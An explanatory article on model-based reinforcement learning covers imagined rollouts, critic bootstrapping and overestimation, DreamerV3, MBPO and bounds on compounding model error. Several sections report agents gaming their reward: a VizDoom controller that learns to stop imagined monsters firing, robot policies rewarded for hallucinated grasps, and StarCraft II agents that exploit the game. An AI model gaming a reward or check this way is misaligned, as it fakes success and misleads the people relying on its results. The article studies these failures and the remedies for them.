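# Why imagined rollouts in learned world models can mislead an actor-critic agent, and how critics are kept stable when they learn from their own predictions

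## How an agent learns from imagined experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go and video games, and to control robots. But it takes a lot of trial and error. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, that strong methods that learn directly from play need millions of frames of an Atari game, equal to many days of play, to match what people achieve in minutes. OpenAI's robot hand needed 100 years of simulated experience to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube.

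Model-based reinforcement learning tries to reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs. The agent records some real experience, trains a neural network on it to predict what each action will lead to, and then practises inside the network. The network is called a world model. A practice run inside it is an imagined rollout, and the number of steps in the run is its horizon.

Training on imagined rollouts can mislead an agent in two ways. First, the world model makes errors, which grow as it predicts further ahead from its own predictions. Second, each rollout stops at some point, so another network, the critic, must estimate the rewards that would have followed, which it learns to do partly from its own estimates. If either network overestimates how well a behaviour works, training will reinforce that behaviour whether or not it works in reality.

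### States, rewards and values

Suppose a robot is in a corridor three squares long, with a stairwell at the left end and a charger at the right. The layout follows a small grid world in Murphy. The state is the square the robot is on, and an action is a step left or right. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the charger and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends when it reaches the charger or the stairwell. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly with some randomness.

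What the robot should maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the robot has a reason to walk right only when it is already beside the charger. With γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce a reward's value, so from the middle square a detour to the left is as good as going straight to the charger. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route is best because each extra step reduces the value of reaching the charger.

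The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows its policy. The value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the expected return if it takes action a first and follows the policy after that. For a robot that heads for the charger, with γ = 0.9, the numbers are these:

| Square | Q of a step right | Q of a step left |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the charger | 0.81 | 0 |
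| Middle | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Next to the charger | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Real agents look much further ahead. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) sets γ to 0.997 for DreamerV3, an agent that learned more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. By the usual rule of thumb, 1/(1 − γ), DreamerV3 looks 333 steps ahead, but its imagined rollouts last only 15 steps. If a task paid the same reward at every step, those 15 steps would account for only about 4 per cent of the return, and the critic would have to estimate the rest.

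### Bootstrapping

The robot could learn V by finishing many episodes and averaging the returns that followed each state. This works, but the returns can vary a lot from one episode to the next, and the robot learns nothing until an episode is over. Most agents take a shortcut. After one step from state s to state s′ with reward r, they move V(s) towards the target

r + γV(s′)

by the rule V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)], where η is the learning rate. The reward r is an observation. V(s′) is the agent's own current estimate, standing in for everything that will happen later. The use of one's own estimate inside the training target is known as bootstrapping.

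If every value starts at zero, η is 1, and the robot walks from the far square to the charger three times, the reward affects the value of one more square on each walk. The first walk changes only the square next to the charger, whose target is 1 + 0 = 1, since the charger's value is zero because the episode ends there. On the second walk the middle square's target becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and on the third the far square's target becomes 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

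Errors spread from state to state in the same way. Suppose V of the middle square were 2, which is impossible in a corridor where no return exceeds 1. The far square's next target would be 1.8, and the update rule has no check to catch the error. When the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state, such errors fade, because each full sweep of exact updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, a standard result given by Murphy. The guaranteed reduction per sweep is 10 per cent at γ = 0.9 but only 0.3 per cent at γ = 0.997. When a neural network replaces the table, an update to one state also changes the values of others, and this guarantee can fail.

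### The training loop

In an actor-critic agent, the policy and the value estimates are separate networks. The actor chooses actions and the critic estimates values. The world model makes a third. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, give the narrow definition common in this field: a learned transition function, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, together with a reward predictor. Many agents, DreamerV3 among them, also predict whether the episode continues. Training then goes round a loop:

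1. The actor picks actions in the real environment, and the agent stores what it observed, did and received in a replay buffer. DreamerV3's buffer holds five million steps.
2. The agent fits the world model to sequences from the buffer.
3. It draws real states from the buffer as starting points. From each one the actor picks an action, the model predicts the outcome, the actor picks again from the predicted state, and so on to the horizon.
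4. The critic trains on the imagined states. Its targets combine the predicted rewards with its own values further along the rollout. (DreamerV3 blends targets of several lengths into a lambda-return.)
5. The actor trains to raise the imagined return.
6. The improved actor goes back to the real environment, and the data it gathers there correct the model in the places where the new behaviour leads.

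The third step starts from real states because the model was trained on data from them. Murphy adds that these states should come from throughout the recorded episodes, since rollouts that always begin at the start of an episode would cover little of what the agent meets later.

An agent can carry out the fifth step, updating the actor, in more than one way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an actor that learns by backpropagation through the whole rollout. Because the world model is differentiable, the agent can calculate how a small change in an early action would alter the final estimate, and adjust the actor to improve it. DreamerV3 uses a cruder estimator called Reinforce, which compares the imagined return after an action with the critic's value for the state before the action. It makes the action more likely if the return was higher and less likely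 if it was lower. It also adds a small bonus for randomness so that the actor keeps exploring. Both methods update the actor without interacting with the real environment. According to the economics survey, no closed-form convergence guarantee exists for this setting.

An agent can make far more decisions in imagination than in the real environment. On Atari games, DreamerV3 makes one training update for every 128 frames, or 32 decisions, because each action lasts four frames. Each update uses a batch of 16 sequences of 64 steps, which gives 1,024 states. If every state in the batch starts one rollout of 15 steps, the actor makes about 15,000 imagined decisions for those 32 real ones.

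Learning from imagined experience can reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs. On DMLab, a suite of 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments, Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 did better after 100 million frames than two earlier agents, IMPALA and R2D2+, did after a billion. They acknowledge that the earlier agents were not designed for data efficiency, so the tenfold gap somewhat overstates the method's advantage. Part of the explanation is that a world model can learn from experience that contains no reward. For example, a robot can learn how corridors work before it has ever found the charger. Hafner and colleagues blocked the model's internal representation from learning from rewards and values in one test and from reconstructing its inputs in another, and found that performance depended mostly on the reconstruction.

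### Dyna and Dreamer

Agents that learn from imagined experience come in two broad styles. The older is named after Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. A Dyna agent trains on both real and simulated transitions. In the simplest version, the corridor robot takes one real step, updates Q from it, and records the outcome in a table. Then it picks an earlier state and action, looks up the recorded outcome, and applies the same update as if it had just taken that step. It repeats this as often as time allows before the next real step. Murphy observes that when the model is a deterministic table, this amounts to replaying old experience. Simulated transitions add something new only when the model can predict outcomes the agent has never recorded, which is also when they can be wrong. MBPO, an influential 2019 agent, is a Dyna-style method that uses neural networks instead of tables.

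Dreamer-style agents train the actor only on imagined rollouts. These take place in a compact latent space, where a short numerical code represents the situation instead of a full camera image. In DreamerV3, the code consists of a recurrent state h, which carries memory from step to step, and z, which summarises the current input. During real experience, an encoder computes z from h and the image. During imagination there is no image, so another network, the dynamics predictor, estimates z from h alone. Training brings this estimate and the encoder's output closer together, and the quality of imagined rollouts is limited by how well the two match. Imagination is faster in latent space because the agent doesn't have to generate images. The policy in IRIS, another agent, takes images as input, so IRIS must decode every imagined step into pixels.

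The two styles overlap a little. DreamerV3's actor learns from imagined rollouts, but its critic also trains on real sequences from the replay buffer, weighted at 0.3 compared with 1 for the imagined ones. Hafner and colleagues added this for environments whose rewards are hard to predict. According to Murphy, DreamerV4 (2025) instead improves its policy by reinforcement learning purely in imagination, using a larger world model fitted to 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play.

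### Two estimates, and an actor that maximises both

Suppose the robot imagines three steps and then stops. Its estimate of the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³V(s₃)

The world model supplies the three rewards and the state s₃, and the critic supplies V(s₃). The model may be wrong, for instance by predicting that the robot rolls through a closed glass door to the charger. Or the model may be right while the critic wrongly assigns a value of 3 to a corner the robot has never visited. The errors can also combine, when the model predicts an impossible state and the critic assigns it a value.

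A longer rollout reduces the weight on the critic's estimate V by an amount that depends on the discount factor γ. After 15 steps, the weight is 0.21 if γ is 0.9 and 0.96 if γ is 0.997. With γ close to 1, almost all of the critic's error therefore carries into the estimated return. The predicted rewards and the critic's values can both be wrong from the first update. Hafner and colleagues noticed that a reward predictor and a critic with random initial weights could produce large imagined rewards and delay learning, so they initialized the output weights of both to zero.

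The actor's training selects whatever scores highest, and a high score can come from a good action or a lucky error. Random errors therefore don't cancel, as they roughly would if the actor's choices did not depend on them. Murphy illustrates this with an example that can be adapted to the corridor. Suppose there is a storeroom beside the square next to the charger. Inside are ten possible actions, each of which ends the episode with a random reward that averages −0.1 and has a standard deviation of 1, so going in is a mistake. If the robot tries each action once and records the reward, the best of the ten records averages about 1.4. After discounting, the storeroom looks worth about 1.3, while the charger is worth only 1. The individual records are unbiased, but taking their maximum introduces a bias. In general, the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as large as the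 maximum of their expected values.

With a hundred tries per action, the noise falls to a tenth and the storeroom's apparent value drops to about 0.05. More real data fixes this problem, but more imagined data may not, because averaging a thousand rollouts through the same faulty model reduces the effect of the model's randomness without correcting its mistake.

Bootstrapping then passes the inflated value to earlier states. Q-learning, which takes an explicit maximum over actions, had long been known to overestimate values. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) showed that actor-critic agents do too, even though their actor improves its actions gradually and never computes a maximum. It proposed adding a second critic and using the lower of the two estimates in the target. The problem remains, and *A Pontryagin Method of Model-based Reinforcement Learning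 via Hamiltonian Actor-Critic* (2026) still starts from the observation that optimistic values compound through bootstrapped updates and that the actor learns to exploit them.

The same selection works on the world model. *RENEW* (2026) describes how a policy trained inside an imperfect model can find transitions that the model gets wrong, and collect high returns there that do not carry over to the real environment. This is called model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that when policies may change their behaviour from one time step to the next, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does, or unless all policies score equally in either the model or the real environment.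 It extends the result to large sets of ordinary policies. The condition for exploitability is weak, because one inverted pair is enough, even if both policies perform very badly and the difference between them is tiny. The proof therefore shows that such a pair exists but leaves open whether training will find it.

Imagined rollouts don't always seem to mislead an agent. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tests an agent that optimises its actions by gradient through a learned model and replans at every step. On Acrobot Swingup, where the agent has to swing up a two-link pendulum, the paper compares predicted with actual returns over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The differences were small, which the paper suggests is probably because the prediction horizon was short enough. This was only one task, and the paper warns that models of other environments may be less accurate. Comparing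 total returns also can't separate the model's errors from the critic's, because a pessimistic model and an optimistic critic could cancel out.

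## Policies that exploit a model's errors: a game agent of 2018 and robot policies of 2026

Some agents have no critic. They score a policy only on the rewards that the world model predicts during a rollout, and do not estimate the rewards that would come after it. If such a policy does well in imagined rollouts but badly in the real environment, the world model's errors are the cause.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an early agent of this kind in *World Models* (not the 2026 work of the same title by Zidan and colleagues). The 2018 paper's account of how the agent exploited its model's errors helped give the problem its name, "model exploitation". According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the phrase became established only after Ha and Schmidhuber's paper and the one that introduced MBPO a year later.

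### A controller trained inside a learned game

The game is Take Cover, a scenario in VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooter Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs at the agent, which can move left, move right or stay put. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to a maximum of 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 consecutive games exceeds 750.

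Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained two networks on them. The first compresses each image into 64 numbers, called z. The second, a recurrent network, predicts the next z and whether the agent dies, and carries memory between steps in a hidden state of 1,024 numbers. Survival is the only reward, so these predictions are enough to simulate the whole game without running Doom. The imagined game ends when the predicted probability of death passes 50 per cent.

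The actor, which Ha and Schmidhuber call the controller, has only 1,088 weights, compared with about six million in the world model. It multiplies each of the 64 numbers in z and the 1,024 in the hidden state by its own weight, adds up the results and squashes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The bottom third of the range means left, the middle third means stay and the top third means right.

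An evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, sets the controller's weights. It draws 64 candidate controllers from a Gaussian distribution, plays 16 games with each and averages the survival times. Then it shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates with the best averages, and draws again. It uses only this average for each candidate and doesn't estimate the value of any state. It doesn't need to bootstrap because each game runs until the agent dies or reaches the time limit.

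### Monsters that never fire

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting. In some imagined games they never fired at all. Sometimes the controller made a fireball vanish as it formed by moving a certain way. The real game doesn't allow this. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually leads to states far from the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. The training data came from random play, so it probably contained few of the sustained, deliberate movements that a trained controller makes.

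The controller's access to the hidden state made the trick easier to find. The recurrent network computes its next prediction from the 1,024 numbers in this state, so they largely determine what the monsters do next in the imagined game. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The controller can respond to the patterns that come before a fireball and choose actions that steer the prediction away from one. In the real game, the network still updates its hidden state from the game's images, but that state does not affect the monsters.

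Hiding these numbers would also have deprived the controller of useful information about what is likely to happen next. In a car-racing task, where Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller in the real environment, access to the hidden state raised the average score from 632 to 906.

Learning agents exploit ordinary software too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, describes StarCraft II agents that learned to leave the combat area, which made the game's built-in AI take over. Unlike the fireball trick, which worked only in a learned copy of a game, this trick worked in the actual game, so the agents kept the reward they had learned to collect.

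### Making the imagined game more random

Ha and Schmidhuber made the trick harder by adding randomness. Their recurrent network outputs a mixture of five Gaussian distributions instead of a single prediction, and the imagined game draws the next z from that mixture. A mixture suits events that either happen or don't, such as a monster firing, because different components can represent different outcomes. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is.

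In the usual formula, the program raises each component's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose there are two components, and the one in which a monster fires has a probability of 10 per cent. That probability is unchanged at τ = 1, but it falls to 1.2 per cent at τ = 0.5 and to about one in 3.5 billion at τ = 0.1. At τ = 1.15 it rises to 13 per cent. A higher temperature also widens each Gaussian, so the fireballs move less predictably.

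Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The figures after ± show the spread of the scores.

| Temperature τ | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
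| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At τ = 0.1 the controller survived almost to the time limit in the model, but only about as long as a random player in the real game. This differs somewhat from the fireball trick, because at such a low temperature the model's monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. The controller therefore never has to learn to dodge, and nearly every controller gets a near-perfect score, so evolution has little basis for choosing among them.

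Higher temperatures bring the danger back and make it harder to suppress. A controller that survives by steering the hidden state has to keep doing so for hundreds of steps, and each random draw can upset its control. It also has to succeed on average over 16 different games, so a sequence of moves that happened to work once helps little. Dodging is then a better strategy, and it carries over to the real game. At τ = 1.15 the controller did better in the real game than in the model, because the model had become harder. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the paper, reports the same real-game score of 1,092.

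The agent learns less from the imagined game when it is too random. Fireballs swerve, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason, so skilful play is rewarded less. At τ = 1.3, the agent's score in the real game fell to 753, barely enough to solve the task, although it played more safely and its scores varied much less.

Finding the best temperature requires testing the controllers in the real game. The imagined scores fall with every increase in τ, so choosing the highest imagined score would select τ = 0.1, the worst of the five temperatures in the real game. The spreads in the table cover only variation between games, not between repeated training runs.

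### False successes in a robot's video model

By 2026, researchers were training robot policies inside models that generate realistic video. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs movements of the robot arm. The policy has already learned to imitate human demonstrations, and WoVR improves it by reinforcement learning in imagination. The world model is a video generator with about five billion parameters, adapted to take the robot's actions as input instead of a text prompt. It generates a short stretch of video, the policy picks its next actions based on the generated frames, and the process repeats. A small classifier gives a reward of 1 when the task looks complete in the frames.

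A real gripper that closes just beside a banana would come up empty, but the video model may generate frames in which the banana rises with it. The classifier then correctly judges that the frames show success and gives a reward of 1, although the real grasp would have failed. Jiang and colleagues call such mismatches hallucinations and identify two causes. The model builds each stretch of video on frames it generated earlier, so small errors grow. And as the policy improves, it acts less like the policy whose recordings trained the model. The first effect is visible on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, where a standard measure of the visual difference between generated and true frames was 0.047 for rollouts of 128 frames and 0.091 for rollouts of 512.

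*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that "hallucinated success", in which the model shows a failed attempt succeeding, was the most common failure of video models trained on human-collected data, which mostly shows tasks going well. Yin and colleagues compared training on six hours of human demonstrations with training on six hours of recordings from a robot that tried varied tasks on its own and often failed. On the same visual measure, the robot's recordings reduced the error for missed grasps from 0.080 to 0.066, but barely changed it for successful attempts (0.084 to 0.082). When they trained a policy inside the model built from demonstrations, using a different learning algorithm from WoVR's, the policy exploited failures that the model did not predict, and its success rate on the real robot fell.

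WoVR updates its policy with GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic and therefore no value estimate to inflate. GRPO can still reinforce a missed grasp if the imagined rollout shows it as a success. It runs a group of imagined rollouts, compares each one's reward with the group's average, and makes the actions in the better rollouts more likely. The standard version also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one rollout out of eight appears to succeed, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the apparent success gets a weight of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If four of the eight appear to succeed, each success gets only +1. A rare false success therefore has a particularly strong effect on the policy.

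### Starting near the decisive moment

If the robot usually fumbles its grasp around frame 200, a rollout from the start of the episode reaches the grasp only after about 200 generated frames, and by then the objects may have drifted or changed shape. WoVR therefore starts some rollouts at keyframes, which are recorded moments shortly before the policy tends to fail. The model receives the episode's first frame, to keep the scene's layout consistent, and the last four real frames before the critical moment, so the first frames it generates cover the grasp. To avoid picking keyframes by hand for every recording, Jiang and colleagues set one starting point per task, based on when the original policy usually starts to fail.

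DreamerV3 also starts its rollouts from recorded states, but WoVR chooses states where failure is likely. The rest of the rollout can still go wrong, but errors have fewer steps to build up before the outcome is decided. WoVR's version of GRPO strengthens this effect by dividing each rollout's contribution by its number of steps up to the first success, which gives each action in a short rollout more weight. This could also hurt training, because the actions leading to a quick false success get the same extra weight.

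WoVR also updates the world model once during training. On LIBERO, Jiang and colleagues trained the model on 1,500 recordings of the original policy, improved the policy in imagination, and then collected 1,000 recordings of the improved policy to retrain the model. They compared the result with reinforcement learning in LIBERO itself and with WMPO, an earlier method that also trains in a video model but lacks these safeguards. Each reinforcement learning method was allowed 2,500 LIBERO recordings for each group of ten tasks. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

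| Training | LIBERO, starting from one demonstration per task | LIBERO, starting from all demonstrations | Franka robot | Piper robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5 | 88.1 | 51.1 | 15.5 |
| GRPO in LIBERO itself | 44.6 | 89.7 | – | – |
| WMPO | 50.9 | 92.4 | 64.5 | 18.9 |
| WoVR | 69.5 | 96.0 | 80.0 | 28.9 |

The gains carried over to real robots, though unevenly. On the Franka arm, the success rate at picking up a banana rose from 37 to 87 per cent. On the less precise Piper arm, the success rate at folding a towel rose from 10 to 20 per cent, or three more successes in 30 attempts.

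Keyframes account for only a small part of the improvement. On two of the four LIBERO groups, WoVR averaged 82.5 per cent success with keyframes and 79.7 without them, while the policy trained only by imitation averaged 50.0. Recordings of the improved policy mattered more. When Jiang and colleagues trained the model on 2,500 recordings of the original policy instead, the average was 77.5. They report no error bars for these comparisons, so the 2.8-point difference with keyframes is weak evidence that they help. The comparisons also cover only the final policies' success rates, not how many false successes the keyframes prevented.

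*Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea. It returns to many points along a recorded attempt, tries different actions from each and compares the outcomes, again without a learned value model. On three tasks with a real robot, its success rates were about 11 percentage points higher than those of the strongest alternative tested. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead penalises stretches of a rollout in which the model hallucinates badly.

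### What the game agent and the robot policies share

In both cases the reward depends on the model's own predictions, so a policy can be rewarded when the recurrent network fails to predict a death or the video model invents a grasp. These errors can mislead the learning algorithm even without a critic, because it can't distinguish them from real achievements. As a result, the policy scores higher in the model than in the real task. The VizDoom controller at τ = 0.5 scored 2,060 in the model and 196 in the game. Jiang and colleagues saw a milder version of this during training, when success in the video model kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. The gap narrowed after they retrained the model on recordings of the improved policy.

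Both remedies also needed the real environment, one to choose a temperature and the other to collect new recordings. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) used the exploits to decide what to record. Their agent uses critics, but the error they found was clearly in the model's video. In that video, a humanoid robot learned to move its hand into a lifting pose, and the box it was supposed to grasp then teleported into the hand. Seven times, they ran policies that exploited such errors on the real robot, recorded what happened and retrained the model. This added 4.4 hours of recordings to the original 16.5, and the final policy lifted the real box in eight attempts out of ten.

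Such repairs can remove the exploits that training finds, but others may remain. The proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It also applies when we compare only policies within any chosen margin of the best, so improving the policy does not guarantee that it won't exploit the model's errors.

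## How one-step errors compound, and why MBPO keeps its rollouts short

Most world models learn to predict a single step. To imagine 50 steps, the agent feeds the model its own prediction 49 times, and each new error adds to those already in the input. The total error grows faster when the individual errors are larger and when the environment amplifies small differences between states.

### How fast errors can grow

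In a deterministic environment, action a moves state s to f(s, a), and a model predicts f̂(s, a). Suppose each prediction is within e of the true next state, and that taking the same action in two different states multiplies the distance between them by at most L, a Lipschitz constant. L can be below 1 for a hanging pendulum with friction, because two nearby swings end at the same point of rest. It is above 1 for a pole balanced on its end, because two poles that are almost upright can fall to opposite sides.

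Let E_k be the distance between the imagined state ŝ and the real state s after k steps. To compare the next pair of states, go by way of f(ŝ), the place where the real environment would have taken the imagined state (leaving out the action, which is the same throughout):

|f̂(ŝ) − f(s)| ≤ |f̂(ŝ) − f(ŝ)| + |f(ŝ) − f(s)| ≤ e + L·E_k

The first part is the new error and the second is the old error, stretched. A rollout starts from a real state, so E₀ = 0, and repeating the step k times gives

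E_k ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)) = e(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply ke when L = 1. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same bound for environments with randomness, using a distance between probability distributions. They also show that it is tight when the model is deterministic and linear, so no better bound holds in general. With e = 0.01 it gives these values:

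| L | After 15 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.32 | 11.6 |

At L = 0.9 the bound never passes 0.1, however long the rollout, because old errors shrink as new ones are added. At L = 1.1 the first error has grown more than a hundredfold by step 50. Doubling the model's accuracy would halve the bound at that step from 11.6 to 5.8, but lowering L to 1.05 would cut it to 2.1. Designers can improve a model's accuracy, but they mostly can't change the environment's L. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) reports a consistent result. In simulated and real-world data, the system's own dynamics affected the size and shape of long-range errors more than anything else.

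Asadi and colleagues extend the bound to values. If the reward changes by at most K per unit of distance and γL is below 1, the error in V for a fixed policy is at most γKe/((1 − γ)(1 − γL)). With γ = 0.99 and L = 1.1, γL is 1.089, so there is no finite bound because errors can grow faster than discounting shrinks them. These are worst cases. Real errors partly cancel, and a joint's range of motion limits how wrong a prediction about it can be.

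### When the model's inputs are its own outputs

The derivation assumed that e stays the same throughout the rollout. But developers usually measure one-step error on real states, and after the first step the model's input is an imagined state. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) calls an input "fake" if it could never occur in the environment. The model has no training data for such inputs, so its error on them can be much larger than e.

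The comparison can also use f̂(s), the model's prediction from the real state, as its intermediate point. Then only errors on real states count, but L has to be the model's own stretching factor, which ordinary training doesn't keep small. The network's design can make a large difference. In 16 of 18 set-ups in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), errors exploded unless the model had layer normalisation, which keeps the predicted states from growing and makes rollouts of hundreds of steps feasible.

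Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, shows how a trivial flaw can ruin a rollout. In a small game, Shooter, a spaceship fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that slides back and forth. The model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the current image, so it can't predict which way a bullseye will move from the middle of its target. It can predict everything else perfectly. But one wrong bullseye produces an image that never occurs in the game, the model makes further mistakes on that image, and within a few steps the targets break up. This happens even when the model has the lowest one-step error possible for a model of its kind. A survey, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), cites other work in which one-step accuracy did not track the agent's performance.

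Talvitie's remedy, Hallucinated Replay, trains the model on its own predictions. The program runs the model and the real game side by side with the same actions. Suppose that after three steps the model has predicted a garbled image z while the game shows s, and the game then moves on to s′. Hallucinated Replay trains the model to predict s′ from z, rather than from s as in ordinary training, so it learns to recover from its own mistakes. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell used a similar method in 2015 to improve long-range forecasts of time series, where no agent chooses actions.

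In Shooter, Talvitie used the model to plan each move by averaging 50 random rollouts of 15 steps. When the bullseyes moved, ordinary training failed entirely, but training on the model's own predictions produced a good policy. Ordinary training did better with fixed bullseyes, which the model could in principle predict perfectly.

The method can penalise even a perfect model. If the environment flips a coin and gets heads while the model imagines tails, training will push the model to predict heads from tails. Training can also make later rollouts worse. If the imagined targets have vanished and the real ones are still there, the model learns that targets appear out of nowhere. Talvitie saw performance collapse in this way when a single model trained on long rollouts. In this experiment, either using a separate model for each step or keeping the training rollouts short avoided the problem.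 The theoretical guarantee covers only deterministic environments and rollouts whose actions don't depend on the current state, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary actor.

Another approach is to stop feeding the model's predictions back into it. The multi-step model of Asadi, Kim and colleagues learns a separate function for each number of steps, which maps the first state and the sequence of actions directly to the outcome. In three simple control tasks, with up to eight steps of look-ahead, it matched or beat a one-step model. The policy still chose its actions from the predicted states in between, so errors could still influence the actions. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) avoids this by having the actor pick a whole sequence of actions from the current state. The model then predicts all the resulting states in one pass. In the real environment, the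 agent carries out only the first action and then chooses again. On 19 simulated humanoid tasks, the method had the best average performance of those compared, including DreamerV3. It also avoids passing gradients back through many model calls, which can be unstable, so smaller prediction errors may explain little of the improvement.

### Many short rollouts from real states

MBPO keeps the one-step model but limits how many times in a row the model predicts from its own output. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, which builds on soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC is an actor-critic algorithm that normally learns only from real transitions and rewards the actor for keeping some randomness in its actions.

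MBPO refits its world model to all the real data at regular intervals. After each real step, it draws 400 states at random from the replay buffer, runs the current actor for k imagined steps from each, and stores the imagined transitions in a second buffer. SAC then trains on these transitions, with 20 to 40 updates per real step. Model-free algorithms usually become unstable with that many updates because they train repeatedly on the same few real transitions.

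The world model is an ensemble of seven networks, each trained on its own random resample of the data. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward. The width of the Gaussian represents randomness in the environment, while the spread between the networks represents lack of data. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. MBPO picks one network at random to predict each step, so a policy that exploits an error in one network will probably face a different network on the next step. This makes errors harder to exploit, much as a higher temperature did in the VizDoom experiments, but it doesn't protect against an error that all seven networks share.

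In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) point out that choosing networks at random adds randomness that the environment doesn't have, and that the rollout amplifies it as each prediction becomes the next input. In their toy example, the imagined trajectories soon spread far wider than the real ones. Their method, Infoprop, estimates how much of the spread comes from disagreement between the networks, removes that part, and stops a rollout once too much uncertainty has built up. They report much longer rollouts and the best results among Dyna-style agents on common benchmark tasks.

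MBPO's rollouts, like DreamerV3's, start from recorded real states, so even one-step rollouts can cover the whole task. Several earlier methods started every rollout at the beginning of an episode. Their models could not stay accurate for the benchmark's full 1,000-step episodes, so those methods were tested on shortened tasks.

A larger k lets the critic train on states further from the real data, but it doesn't put more predicted rewards into each target, because SAC's critic always bootstraps after a single step. Short rollouts can also do harm, because the critic may have to bootstrap from final states on which it never trains.

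### What the return bounds favour

Janner and colleagues wanted to know when a better return in the model guarantees a better return in reality. They prove bounds of the form

real return ≥ return in the model − C

so that any policy change that raises the model's return by more than C must help in reality too. C depends on the largest possible reward, r_max, and on two kinds of error. The first, ε_m, is the model's one-step error on data from the policy that collected them. The second, ε_π, is how far the new policy has moved from that policy. Both are total variation distances, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

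For rollouts that run from the start of the task to its end,

C = 2γr_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4r_max·ε_π/(1 − γ)

The first term is the compounding error. The real and imagined distributions of states drift apart by a fixed amount per step, as in the case L = 1, and the discounted sum of this growing gap produces the square in 1/(1 − γ)². The policy shift counts twice because the proof compares the new policy with the old one in both the real environment and the model. The second term covers the different actions the two policies take in the same state. With γ = 0.99, ε_m = 0.01 and no policy change, C is 198 times r_max. No return can exceed 100 times r_max, so the bound gives no useful guarantee here.

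For rollouts of k steps that branch from real states, the bound becomes

C = 2r_max·[γ^(k+1)·ε_π/(1 − γ)² + (γ^k + 2)·ε_π/(1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)]

The first term accounts for starting from states that an older policy visited. It shrinks as k grows, because the new policy has more steps to move away from those states. The second again covers the difference in actions, and part of it also shrinks. The third is the model's error, which grows with every step.

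Working out the difference between k and k + 1 shows why this bound favours no rollout at all. One more step changes the bracket by

(ε_m + 2ε_π − γ^k·ε_π)/(1 − γ)

Since γ^k is never more than 1, this is always positive. Each extra step makes the guarantee worse, so the best choice is k = 0, which means not using the model. The 2ε_π term causes this. The model's error is measured only on the old policy's data, so the bound has to allow for the fastest possible rise in error as the policy changes.

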